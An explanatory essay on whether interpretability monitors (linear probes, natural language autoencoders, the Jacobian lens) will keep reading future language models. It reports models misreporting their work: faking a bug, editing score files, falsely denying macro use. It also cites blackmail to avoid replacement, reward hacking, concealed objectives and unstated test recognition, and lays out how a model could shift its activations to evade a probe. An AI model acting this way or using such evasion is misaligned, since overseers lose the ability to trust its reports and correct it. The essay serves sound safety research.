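# Whether present models' failure to hide their internals tells us if future models will evade interpretability

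## Reading a model's internals, and the inference in question

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network computes to produce its output. Researchers have built tools for assessing large language models, the networks behind chatbots and software agents, from the numbers inside them as well as from their text. With these tools, they can often detect something the text leaves out, for instance that a report is false or that the model has recognized a task as a test.

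These results concern today's models. Safety researchers worry more about future systems that are strategically capable, meaning that they can model their overseers, plan around them and keep to the plan over many steps. People draw opposite conclusions from the present evidence about whether the tools would still work on such systems, and both arguments depend on what the tools measure.

### Activations and the residual stream

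A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands of entries, and it sends these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

new vector = old vector + output of the layer

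The running total for each token is called the residual stream. An update can use the vectors of earlier tokens, so information from the start of a document can reach the end. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

Activations are all the numbers a network computes at its layers while it processes text. Most monitors read the residual stream, because every layer takes its input from there and puts its output back. Much of what the stream carries never appears in the text, because the model outputs only one token from a fixed vocabulary at each step, while the vector behind that token may hold the topic, the tone, a partial plan for the sentence and more.

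A white-box monitor judges a model from its activations, and may also use its text. A black-box monitor uses only the text, which may include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

### How to build a probe

The simplest white-box monitor, and the one with the longest record, is the linear probe: a small classifier that detects one property from activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit the idea to Alain and Bengio in 2016 and set out the usual recipe. The builder collects texts and labels each one as having the property or not. The model processes every text, and the builder records one vector per token at a fixed layer, usually somewhere in the middle of the stack. An optimiser then looks for a set of weights, one for each entry of the vector, that gives high scores to the positive examples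 and low scores to the rest. For a text of n tokens with vectors x₁ to xₙ and weights w, the score is

score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where w·x means "multiply entry by entry and add up". Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the text lies along it. The last step is to choose a threshold. The monitor flags any text that scores above it.

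A direction can also be found without labels or an optimiser. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model represents a concept such as bread. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted the average of the same recording for 99 unrelated words. The result is a direction for bread, and they project other activations onto it. Newer monitors, including natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, return words instead of a score.

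An invented example with two numbers per text shows the procedure. Suppose four honest texts give the activations (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and four dishonest ones give (2, 2), (3, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 2). The honest average is (1, 1) and the dishonest average is (3, 2). A simple way to fit a direction is to subtract the honest average from the dishonest one, which gives (2, 1), so the score of an activation (x, y) is 2x + y. (A strict projection also divides by the direction's length, which rescales all scores equally and keeps their order.) The honest average scores 3 and the dishonest average 8. A threshold halfway between, at 5.5, separates all eight training texts.

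Nine new texts are a harder test:

| New text | Activation | Score | Flagged at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | (4, 1) | 9 | yes |
| Dishonest | (3, 2) | 8 | yes |
| Honest | (2, 3) | 7 | yes |
| Dishonest | (3, 0) | 6 | yes |
| Honest | (1, 3) | 5 | no |
| Dishonest | (2, 0) | 4 | no |
| Honest | (1, 1) | 3 | no |
| Honest | (0, 2) | 2 | no |
| Honest | (0, 0) | 0 | no |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positive examples that the monitor flags. Here it flags three of the four dishonest texts, so recall is 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags, here one honest text in five, or 20%. Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising it to 7.5 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 50%. Lowering it to 3.5 raises recall to 100%, but the monitor also flags two of the five honest texts.

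AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well scores separate positive from negative examples without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, four dishonest and five honest texts make 20 pairs, and if the dishonest text scores higher in 17 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

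### What a good score leaves open

Papers on probes most often report AUROC, which can make a probe look better than it would be in use because it averages over all thresholds, including unusable ones. Suppose one agent run in 10,000 contains a lie. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would then raise about a hundred false alarms for every lie it has a chance to catch. In practice, the useful measure is recall at a very low false-positive rate.

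In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the gap. They ran AI agents on simulated everyday tasks in email, shopping and payment applications, put them under various kinds of pressure, and had a judge model compare each agent's report with the record of what it had done. They then fed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained probes on its activations. Their probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Google's Gemini models, 37 with such a claim and 295 without. It caught all 37 at a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, but only 21 (56.8%) at 2% and 7 (18.9%) at 1%.

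The 1% false alarm rate is more lenient than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues set it per turn and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, about 15% of honest runs of that length would set off at least one. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Gemini had already written. The results are therefore little evidence about whether Gemini could have kept the same signal out of its own activations.

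A probe can also score well without detecting what it is meant to detect. In its review of earlier work, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) includes the warning that an AUROC of 0.998 need not mean that a monitor identifies malicious content. If all the malicious examples in a test set share a format or a topic, a probe can score well by detecting that instead, and the fault appears only when the data change. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a related problem when probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones.

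### Why laboratories read activations

The first reason is that text can be false. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a mailbox. It used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. An investigator with the execution record can catch that. It is harder to catch a model whose text contains no trace of the problem. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) describes a toy version of this case. The team, part of an AI safety research organisation, trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a question about physics, and to deny having any such goal. The model denied the goal convincingly when a black-box monitor questioned it, and admitted it only when given a password.

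The second reason is that activations seemed harder to fake. FAR.AI's team argues that a model probably needs a consistent internal representation of the truth, and of the fact that it is deceiving someone, to lie only where nobody will notice or to invent plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour. The team grants that a model could learn to answer "no" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex. It also argues that internal representations are "load-bearing", meaning that the model uses them to do its work, so suppressing them tends to damage its abilities. Building entirely new ones late in training is also difficult.

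Probes also add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI does something similar for two of its models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor activations while the model writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has decided whether to block it. OpenAI trains these classifiers anew for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. So even if a new model hides nothing, developers have to rebuild their probes for it and show that they work.

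These systems mostly guard against misuse by users, who can affect the activations only by changing the prompt. If a monitor of the model's own conduct has an adversary, it is the network that produces the activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a regular digest of research papers, compares Google DeepMind's probes with similar ones at Anthropic and notes that neither addresses the possibility that a model learns through training to evade its probe.

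Laboratories have begun to use probes for that second purpose too. In late October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI described a four-layer system for catching agents that act outside their instructions, with activation probes as the first layer. The company sets the probes to catch as much as possible, since later layers can sort out the false alarms. To check what the probes miss, it also sends on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to review by another model.

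Demand for this kind of monitor may well grow. The LessWrong forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces OpenAI's assessment that its GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models. The remedies OpenAI is investigating include alternatives to monitoring the chain of thought, such as methods that use activations. If activations are to replace written reasoning in some monitoring, it matters a good deal whether they will stay readable.

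### The two inferences

The reassuring inference runs from the openness of present models to the openness of future ones:

1. Present models are readable. White-box monitors find facts in their activations that their text does not state.
2. They are readable because they cannot hide. They lack the ability to change their activations so that a monitor reports nothing.
3. This inability will persist in more capable systems, including strategically capable ones.
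4. So future systems will be readable too.

Few researchers would endorse the inference without qualification. FAR.AI's team comes closest, but it claims only that during ordinary reinforcement learning, hiding from probes will be harder for a model than hiding from monitors that see only text. Besides the load-bearing argument, the team argues that ordinary training puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs. Its claim is about the models that such training produces, and the inference extends it to systems that might hide on purpose.

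The pessimistic inference starts from experiments in which researchers trained models against white-box monitors:

1. Models trained in this way can evade the monitors. They keep the behaviour or the thought, and a monitor that would normally detect it reports nothing.
2. They can do so because of something general about neural networks, such as spare room to represent the same thing in a form the monitor misses, and not because of a weakness in particular monitors or an artificial feature of the experiments.
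3. Future systems will come under comparable pressure to hide, from their training or from their own plans, and will have the means to respond to it.
4. So future systems will defeat their monitors.

The published position is milder here too. Kowalski and colleagues cite such training experiments as a known failure of activation monitoring. This monitoring depends on the assumption that nothing is deliberately distorting the readings, which they conclude "may be weak". They recommend measuring the risk in each new generation of models.

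The two arguments have compatible starting points. A model could be perfectly readable while nothing rewards hiding, then become unreadable after training that rewards it. The arguments conflict only when both are applied to the same future system, and that conflict depends on their middle premises.

"Not hiding compared with being unable to hide" examines whether premise 2 of the reassuring inference correctly explains premise 1. "Whether present models can change their own activations when asked" tests premise 2 directly. "How quickly models gained control over their written reasoning" bears on premise 3, because written reasoning is the nearest precedent for how long such an inability lasts.

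"What happens when models are trained against a monitor" tests premises 1 and 2 of the pessimistic argument. "What could differ in a strategically capable system" examines premise 3 of both arguments. "How much the present evidence should count" examines the step from premises to conclusion in both arguments, by comparing how probable the observations are if future systems will be readable with how probable the observations are if future systems will not be.

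## Not hiding compared with being unable to hide

A model that cannot hide its internals looks exactly the same from outside as one that could but has never tried. The reassuring inference holds that present models are readable because they cannot hide. Listing what must be true before a system deliberately evades a white-box monitor helps separate the two cases.

### Four conditions for deliberate evasion

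1. Motive: the system has something to conceal, some fact about its behaviour or plans whose discovery would get in the way of its goals.
2. Expectation: it treats it as a real possibility that someone will read its internals, and not only its text.
3. Control: it can change what the reader sees.
4. Capacity: it can still do its task while making that change.

Deliberate evasion requires four things: something to conceal, awareness that someone might look inside the model, control over its internals, and enough capacity. A readable model may lack any of these, and we can't tell which from a successful reading. Only a lack of control or capacity makes a model unable to hide. If a model has nothing to conceal, or never considers that someone might look inside it, it is readable for reasons that could disappear even if its abilities stay the same.

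The two-number probe from the previous section shows how control and capacity differ. It scored an activation (x, y) as 2x + y and flagged anything above 5.5, so a dishonest text at (3, 2) scored 8 and was flagged. If the network moves that activation to (2, 4), the score is still 8, so the network has changed its internals without changing the probe's score. Moving it to (3, −1) instead lowers the score to 5, and the probe no longer flags the text. If the later layers need only x for the task, hiding this way doesn't hurt performance. If they also need y, the model does the task worse. FAR.AI's argument that internal representations are load-bearing is mainly an argument about capacity.

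These conditions describe deliberate hiding. Training can also produce hiding in a network that plans nothing, because an optimiser doesn't need a motive or an expectation. The section "What happens when models are trained against a monitor" covers this case.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a few short passages of English, then tests them by trying to rebuild the activation from the words alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

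The tool has two modules, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token's usual vector, and it writes a description z. The reconstructor never sees h. It reads z and produces its own estimate of h. Training pushes both modules to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

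loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls. If a description leaves out something important about h, the reconstructor can't recover it, so including it raises the verbalizer's reward.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. In some early runs they became garbled even as the reconstructions improved, so the researchers now begin by fine-tuning both modules on summaries that another Claude model wrote. They measure quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a good deal of what an activation contains.

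The descriptions also contain made-up details. When the tool was given a passage about Korean historical records, its output included the false claim that the text referred to a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes more than details and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model seemed to think it was being tested but didn't say so in writing. A separate experiment measured how often this happened across 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A grader model then checked the 50 descriptions, one per token, for signs that the model recognized a test, and marked the transcript if at least one description showed this.

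By this measure, recognition exceeded 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never stated a suspicion in its text. Stated recognition passed 5% on only one evaluation, a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

The 5% line is not far above the noise. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the measure flagged two, or 4%, and both were about designing evaluations. There is also no way to check the readings against what the model "really" believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect such a belief. They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The readings moved as expected, although several of the differences from realistic rewriting were within noise. This supports using the tool for comparisons,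 but not interpreting a reading of 20% as the model being 20% sure.

One example from another model, Claude Mythos Preview, looks more like deception. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Descriptions of its activations presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, but its written output never mentioned that purpose.

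### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations by asking which words they dispose the model to produce, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream would shift the final layer's vector, both at the same token and at all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts, which leaves one matrix J per layer. To read an activation h, they compute

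word scores = W × J × h

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. (A rescaling step comes before W.) The highest-scoring words are the readout. Averaging removes effects that belong to one particular context and keeps what the activation tends to make the model say in general.

Some of the readouts come from the same pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one session the model had to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, failed, and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where the model's writing turned towards this plan, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the text contained any word about deception. In another session the model edited a score file instead of improving the system the score measured. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the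 false values.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether such representations affect behaviour. In a blackmail scenario of the same kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5's readouts included "fake" and "fictional" from early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. So the representations the lens detected affected the model's behaviour, at least in this scenario.

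The lens also detected misbehaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues had produced a model that does this by fine-tuning it on documents describing such tricks and then using reinforcement learning on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in its lens readouts near the start of the response, but were essentially absent from a baseline model's. The signal was already present after the fine-tuning on documents, grew with the coding training, and weakened somewhat after safety training, which had also removed part of the misbehaviour.

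*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses a trained classifier to detect the same kind of misconduct. The study fine-tunes two small add-ons to a language model, one on general instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, and records the residual stream while each version writes. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation into a small number of active features, process these recordings, and the classifier then estimates whether the whole response is a hack. The model learned to hack before the monitor existed, so it had not been trained to evade that monitor.

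Both Anthropic papers also examine a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to conceal an objective. It learned in training that reward models, the networks that score answers during training, share exploitable biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It caters to these biases and hides this from users. At the start of its responses, even to prompts as neutral as a multiplication, the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words. Neither word appeared in a baseline model. With natural language autoencoders, auditing agents could work out the root of the behaviour without seeing the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably achieved with earlier tools.

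### Whether anything rewarded hiding

The table sorts these results by motive, expectation, and whether training rewarded the model for making its activations harder to read.

| Result | Something to conceal? | Reason to expect a reader of activations? | Reward for hiding activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 recognizes tests (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Little, particularly on capability tests | No sign of one | None described |
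| Mythos Preview misleads a grader (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Yes | Only a grader of its output | None described |
| Opus 4.6 invents a bug (Gurnee and colleagues) | Yes | No sign of one | None described |
| Model trained to hack coding tasks (Gurnee and colleagues) | Probably | No sign of one | None described |
| Add-on fine-tuned on hacking examples (*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*) | Unclear | No sign of one | None described; the monitor came later |
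| Model with a concealed objective (both Anthropic papers) | Yes, by training | Only users reading its answers | None described; it learned to conceal in its answers |

The table has no columns for control or capacity because none of these results tests them. Gurnee and colleagues did separately tell models not to think about a concept, with imperfect success, and the next section discusses this kind of test. In every row, the model was readable while under no pressure to hide. Together, the results support the claim that present models are readable, but they offer very little support for the explanation that these models cannot hide.

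The model with the concealed objective comes closest to an exception, because training had taught it to keep that objective out of its answers. It evidently did not defeat either tool, so if learning to conceal the objective in text also made its activations harder to read, the effect was too small to matter here. That is mildly reassuring about systems whose training targets only their text. It is not evidence that the model would have failed to hide its objective if training had targeted its activations too.

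Training on text can change activations, so "nothing rewarded hidden activations" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked for one. The training scored only the text of the reflections. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens output on tasks where nobody interrupted. On a test of whether the model would admit that an agent had fabricated a bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for the new words brought the score back up to 0.22.

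In the reflection experiment, the readout and the behaviour improved together, as an overseer would hope. The experiment shows that training can change a white-box monitor's readout even when no such monitor is used in training. It doesn't show whether ordinary training could change the readout without changing the behaviour.

### Cases that strain the distinction

A card player who touches his ear whenever he has good cards is easy to read. If he has only ever played with his family for matchsticks, that doesn't show that he can't stop, because he has never had a reason to. We would learn little about whether he can from watching another hundred of these games ("How much the present evidence should count" covers the statistics of unseen hiding). It would be more informative to tell him about the habit, have him play for money, and see whether he stops touching his ear and whether he plays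 worse because he is concentrating on it.

It also matters whether the habit helps the player. Touching his ear contributes nothing to his game, but he might move his lips to keep count of the cards. He might then be able to stop only by losing count, in which case he has control but lacks capacity. The removal experiment on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that its representations of being tested are more like the lip movements than the ear touching, since removing them changed what the model did. But a player can learn to count without moving his lips. Similarly, a model might do the same work using a different form of the representation that the lens misses, and removing the old form doesn't test for that.

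A model that suspects it is being tested but does not know about the lens is harder to classify. If it does not mention its suspicion, it may sometimes be concealing it, but often there is no reason to think so. For example, a model given a chemistry question from a well-known benchmark is not asked whether it recognizes the benchmark, and a student who recognizes an old exam question does not usually write that down either.

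A model may also have a motive to hide its suspicion, and leave it out of the answer because it expects someone to read the answer, without trying to hide it from someone reading its activations. Something like this happened in an Opus 4.6 transcript, where the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't mention this in its reply to the user. The system prompt had described tool calls as private. The lens showed "hiding" at the tool call and "secret" after the wrong output arrived. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the model tried to keep the substitution out of its activations. It didn't expect them to be read, so whether it could have hidden the substitution from the lens as well remains open.

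If present models fail to hide their internals only because they don't expect them to be read, that may change without the models gaining any new skill. Descriptions of the Jacobian lens are now public, so later models can learn about it from their training data, and a user can tell a present model about it in a prompt. The training text of present models probably also included general descriptions of interpretability, including the logit lens, an older and simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. It is unknown whether that knowledge affects a model while it works on a chemistry question.

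### Passive and active obstacles

A tool can also misread a model that hides nothing. On the blackmail evaluation, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the natural language autoencoder detected the suspicion, so reading the transcripts would have been more effective. This is partly because of sampling, since 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response thousands of tokens long. But even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the autoencoder's descriptions did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the relation between written and detected suspicion to future work.

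The Jacobian lens also misses some information that the model uses. When a passage called for a continuation in the past tense, the model supplied one, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens's output while the model read the passage. When the model was instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear over the same text. The model used the information in both cases, but the lens found it only when the task was to name it. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that automatic, well-practised computations can run outside the part of the activations that the lens reads, and they warn that a thoroughly reinforced misbehaviour might do so too. Plans whose key idea has no single-word name may also be hard to find.

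*Circumventing interpretability*, Lee Sharkey's 2022 essay for the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes passive obstacles to interpretation, which arise in the normal course of learning without any intent, from active obstacles, which are intentional. The four conditions apply to active obstacles. A passive obstacle requires no motive, expectation or control, but the result may be just as bad if it causes an overseer to miss something dangerous.

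For example, when an autoencoder read a layer just before the midpoint of the model with the concealed objective, its output included the model's knowledge of reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through included particular biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the reward model behind them. An auditor with access only to the later layer would have seen the odd habits but missed the motive that connected them, even though the model had done nothing to hide it there.

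Future systems could become harder to read without ever hiding anything. This weakens the inference that future models will stay readable because present ones fail to hide their internals, whether or not models gain control over those internals. Passive obstacles also complicate the pessimistic case. If a probe stops working after further training, the model may have learned to evade it, or ordinary learning may have moved the representation the probe detected.

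When a tool stops detecting deception in a model, researchers can investigate why by testing it on facts the model has no reason to conceal, such as verb tense. If the tool stops detecting both at the same time, general drift in the model's representations is the more likely explanation. If it fails only on deception, deliberate hiding becomes more plausible, but training that dealt mostly with deception could have changed just those representations without any intent to hide them.

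## Whether present models can change their own activations when asked

The most direct way to test whether a model can change its activations is to ask it to. The model then doesn't need to have a secret of its own or suspect that anyone is looking inside it, so a failure would suggest that it lacks the control or capacity to do so. That would support premise 2 of the reassuring inference, that present models are readable because they cannot hide.

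Any model can change its activations by writing different text. This doesn't help a model that has to write a particular text, such as a false report, while hiding the falsehood from a monitor that reads its activations. That model would need activation control, the ability to change its activations in a requested direction independently of what it writes. Most of the experiments below therefore fix the text and vary only what the prompt asks the model to do while writing it.

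### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Work on this question follows the design of an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told nine Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In comparison trials, the prompt told them not to think about the word. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at each token of the sentence and a direction for the word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Directions for other unrelated words supplied a baseline.

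All nine models represented a word such as "aquariums" less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to. In most of them the representation was still above the baseline, so the instruction did not keep the word out of their activations. In Claude Opus 4.1, promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

The models seem to respond to the request itself, not only to a word in a positive or negative phrase. Lindsey checked this on Opus 4.1 with prompts that contained the same words but no request, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between the positive and negative versions became much smaller or vanished.

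The effect appeared mainly in the second half of the layers. In the Claude 3 models it lasted to the final layer, which determines the next token, as though the model were about to write the word. In Opus 4.1 it had faded by the final layer, so the newer model could represent a word in its activations without becoming more likely to write it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to run a similar test on later Claude models. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in the lens readout at several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", so the model was doing a calculation unrelated to the text it was copying.

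Without an instruction, the target word almost never appeared in the lens. It appeared more often when the models were told to ignore it, though far less often than when they were told to focus on it. Psychologists call this the white bear effect, in which people who try not to think of a white bear think of one more than people who weren't asked to avoid it. The models suppressed the word even less well when told "don't think about" it than when told to "ignore" it. In one case where a model failed to suppress a thought it was told to avoid, the lens showed "damn".

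This kind of control doesn't require an advanced model. The forum post *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* replicates Lindsey's experiment on open-weight models and finds the effect even at a billion parameters or fewer, with no trend by size. The post suggests that the effect may come from a simple mechanism, in which the model's attention tags the named word in the prompt, rather than from the model's knowledge of its own states. Lindsey also allows that the ability may not require introspection. If the mechanism is that simple, the control may not extend to a property the prompt doesn't name, or to a thought the model needs for its work.

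### The Activation Controllability Benchmark

Kowalski and colleagues turned Lindsey's task into a standard test, published in August 2026. They ran it on 25 open-weight models from seven families, ranging from 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences while the prompt told it what to do with one of ten concepts, such as bread, denim or volcanoes. The researchers discarded a trial if the copy differed too much from the original, then projected the residual stream onto the direction for the concept.

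To express the size of an effect they use a sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = (mean projection with the instruction − mean projection without it) / standard deviation without it

The standard deviation measures how much the projection varies from sentence to sentence when the prompt never mentions the concept. Suppose the projections onto bread average 10 without an instruction, with a standard deviation of 2. If "think about bread" raises the average to 26, d′ is 8. If "do not think about bread" gives an average of 9, d′ is −0.5, and the benchmark flips the sign so that a positive number means successful suppression.

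A d′ of 8 would be enormous in most of psychology, but here it mainly reflects how little the baseline varies, since none of the 50 sentences has anything to do with bread. It doesn't mean that the model represents bread eight times as strongly as usual.

Five of the six measures use d′ or a close variant. The sixth, Dial Rank, is a rank correlation that equals 1 if four requested levels of intensity always come out in the right order.

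| Measure | What it tests | Lowest to highest of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Raising a concept on request | 0.74 to 16.06 |
| Suppress | Pushing a concept below its level without any instruction | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | Setting a concept to one of four intensities | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | Raising it only at the start, middle or end of the sentence | −0.22 to 6.77 |
| Coverage | Raising it on every type of word, scored on the weakest type | −0.54 to 4.03 |
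| Layer Targeting | Raising it only at a layer the prompt names | −0.035 to 0.054 |

Kowalski and colleagues combine the six marks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the sixth root. A low mark reduces the geometric mean more than it would a plain average, so a model needs broad control to score well. For example, five marks of 0.8 and one of 0.05 give a plain average of 0.68 but a geometric mean of (0.8⁵ × 0.05)^(1/6) = 0.50.

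The benchmark first converts each measure to a mark p, where 0.5 stands for no control and 1 for full control. It then computes

overall score = 2 × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆)^(1/6) − 1

which gives 0 for a model with no control on any measure and 1 for perfect control on all of them. Because a total lack of control counts as 0.5 and not as 0, the penalty is milder than in the example. A model with five perfect marks and no control on the sixth would still score 0.78. For Llama 3.1 8B the marks come to about 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50, in the order of the table. Their geometric mean is 0.77 and the overall score 0.54.

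For Engage, Temporal Control and Coverage, "full control" means performing slightly better than the best model in the group. The overall score is useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.54 doesn't mean a model has about half of all possible control.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest at 0.538, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored lowest at 0.059. Size made no consistent difference, and the largest model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.271. Within most families, the newer models scored lower. Among Google's Gemma models, for example, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.389, Gemma 3 27B 0.351 and Gemma 4 31B 0.249. No model could confine a concept to a particular layer. In a separate test, models also couldn't confine a concept to punctuation or to adjectives.

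Low Engage scores don't necessarily mean that newer models are losing control over their activations. A model can score low because it doesn't represent the concept, or because it represents it in a form that the direction doesn't detect. The Jacobian lens also worked least well on the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B, even when the prompt told them to think about the concept. Kowalski and colleagues mention that control may have moved into subtler forms, in which case the low scores would be bad news for monitoring.

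The overall score is also a weak guide to hiding, because Suppress, the most relevant measure, makes up only a sixth of it. Gemma 4 31B pushed concepts further below their normal level than any other model did, but finished 21st of 25 overall. Most models only brought the concept back to about the level it would have had if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

The two studies used different measures, which may partly explain why that looks like better suppression than Lindsey found. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of an activation, whereas a projection also depends on its length. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, under "do not think", the activations still pointed towards the concept more than usual, but they were shorter, which brought the projection near its normal level. Whether a model "returned to baseline" therefore depends partly on which of these a monitor measures.

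#### Control during training and under load

Kowalski and colleagues tracked the score during the training of two Olmo models, which are open models whose developers publish snapshots from the middle of training. The score was about 0.09 to 0.23 early in pre-training, about 0.38 at the end of pre-training, and 0.40 to 0.42 after the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. No stage trained the models to control their activations.

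Some of this rise must come from learning to follow instructions, because a model that doesn't understand "think about bread" can't comply. The benchmark can't separate this from growing control over activations. But most of the rise happened before the models were trained as assistants, which suggests that a developer would not prevent it just by leaving something out of that training.

A further experiment tested capacity by having Gemma 3 27B factor the derivatives of polynomials while thinking about a named concept. The model's accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest of five difficulty levels to 11% on the hardest. The concept remained detectable in its activations at every level except perhaps the hardest, with a slight decline that could be noise. The instruction to think about the concept did not make the model's answers worse.

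So this model can keep an irrelevant concept in its activations during a demanding task with little loss of performance. This is only limited evidence about hiding, which involves removing something from the activations, possibly something the task depends on. If FAR.AI is right that internal representations are load-bearing, removing something the task needs would hurt performance considerably. The polynomial experiment doesn't test that prediction.

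### Learning from a score

In all these experiments, the prompt names the concept. Evading a real probe would usually be harder, because the model would not be told which direction the probe measures. Separate research tests whether models can find such a direction by trial and error.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with a method adapted from neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal derived from their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers chose a direction in the model's activations and labelled sentences 1 or 0 according to how the activations on each sentence projected onto it. They showed the model a series of these labelled sentences, then asked it to imitate one of the labels. In one version the model wrote a new sentence, and in another the researchers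 supplied the sentence and looked only for a shift in the activations.

The models moved their activations as asked, and did better with more examples. They did best along a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. They had some success along principal components, directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, but much less along the low-ranking ones. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control a limited part of their own activity.

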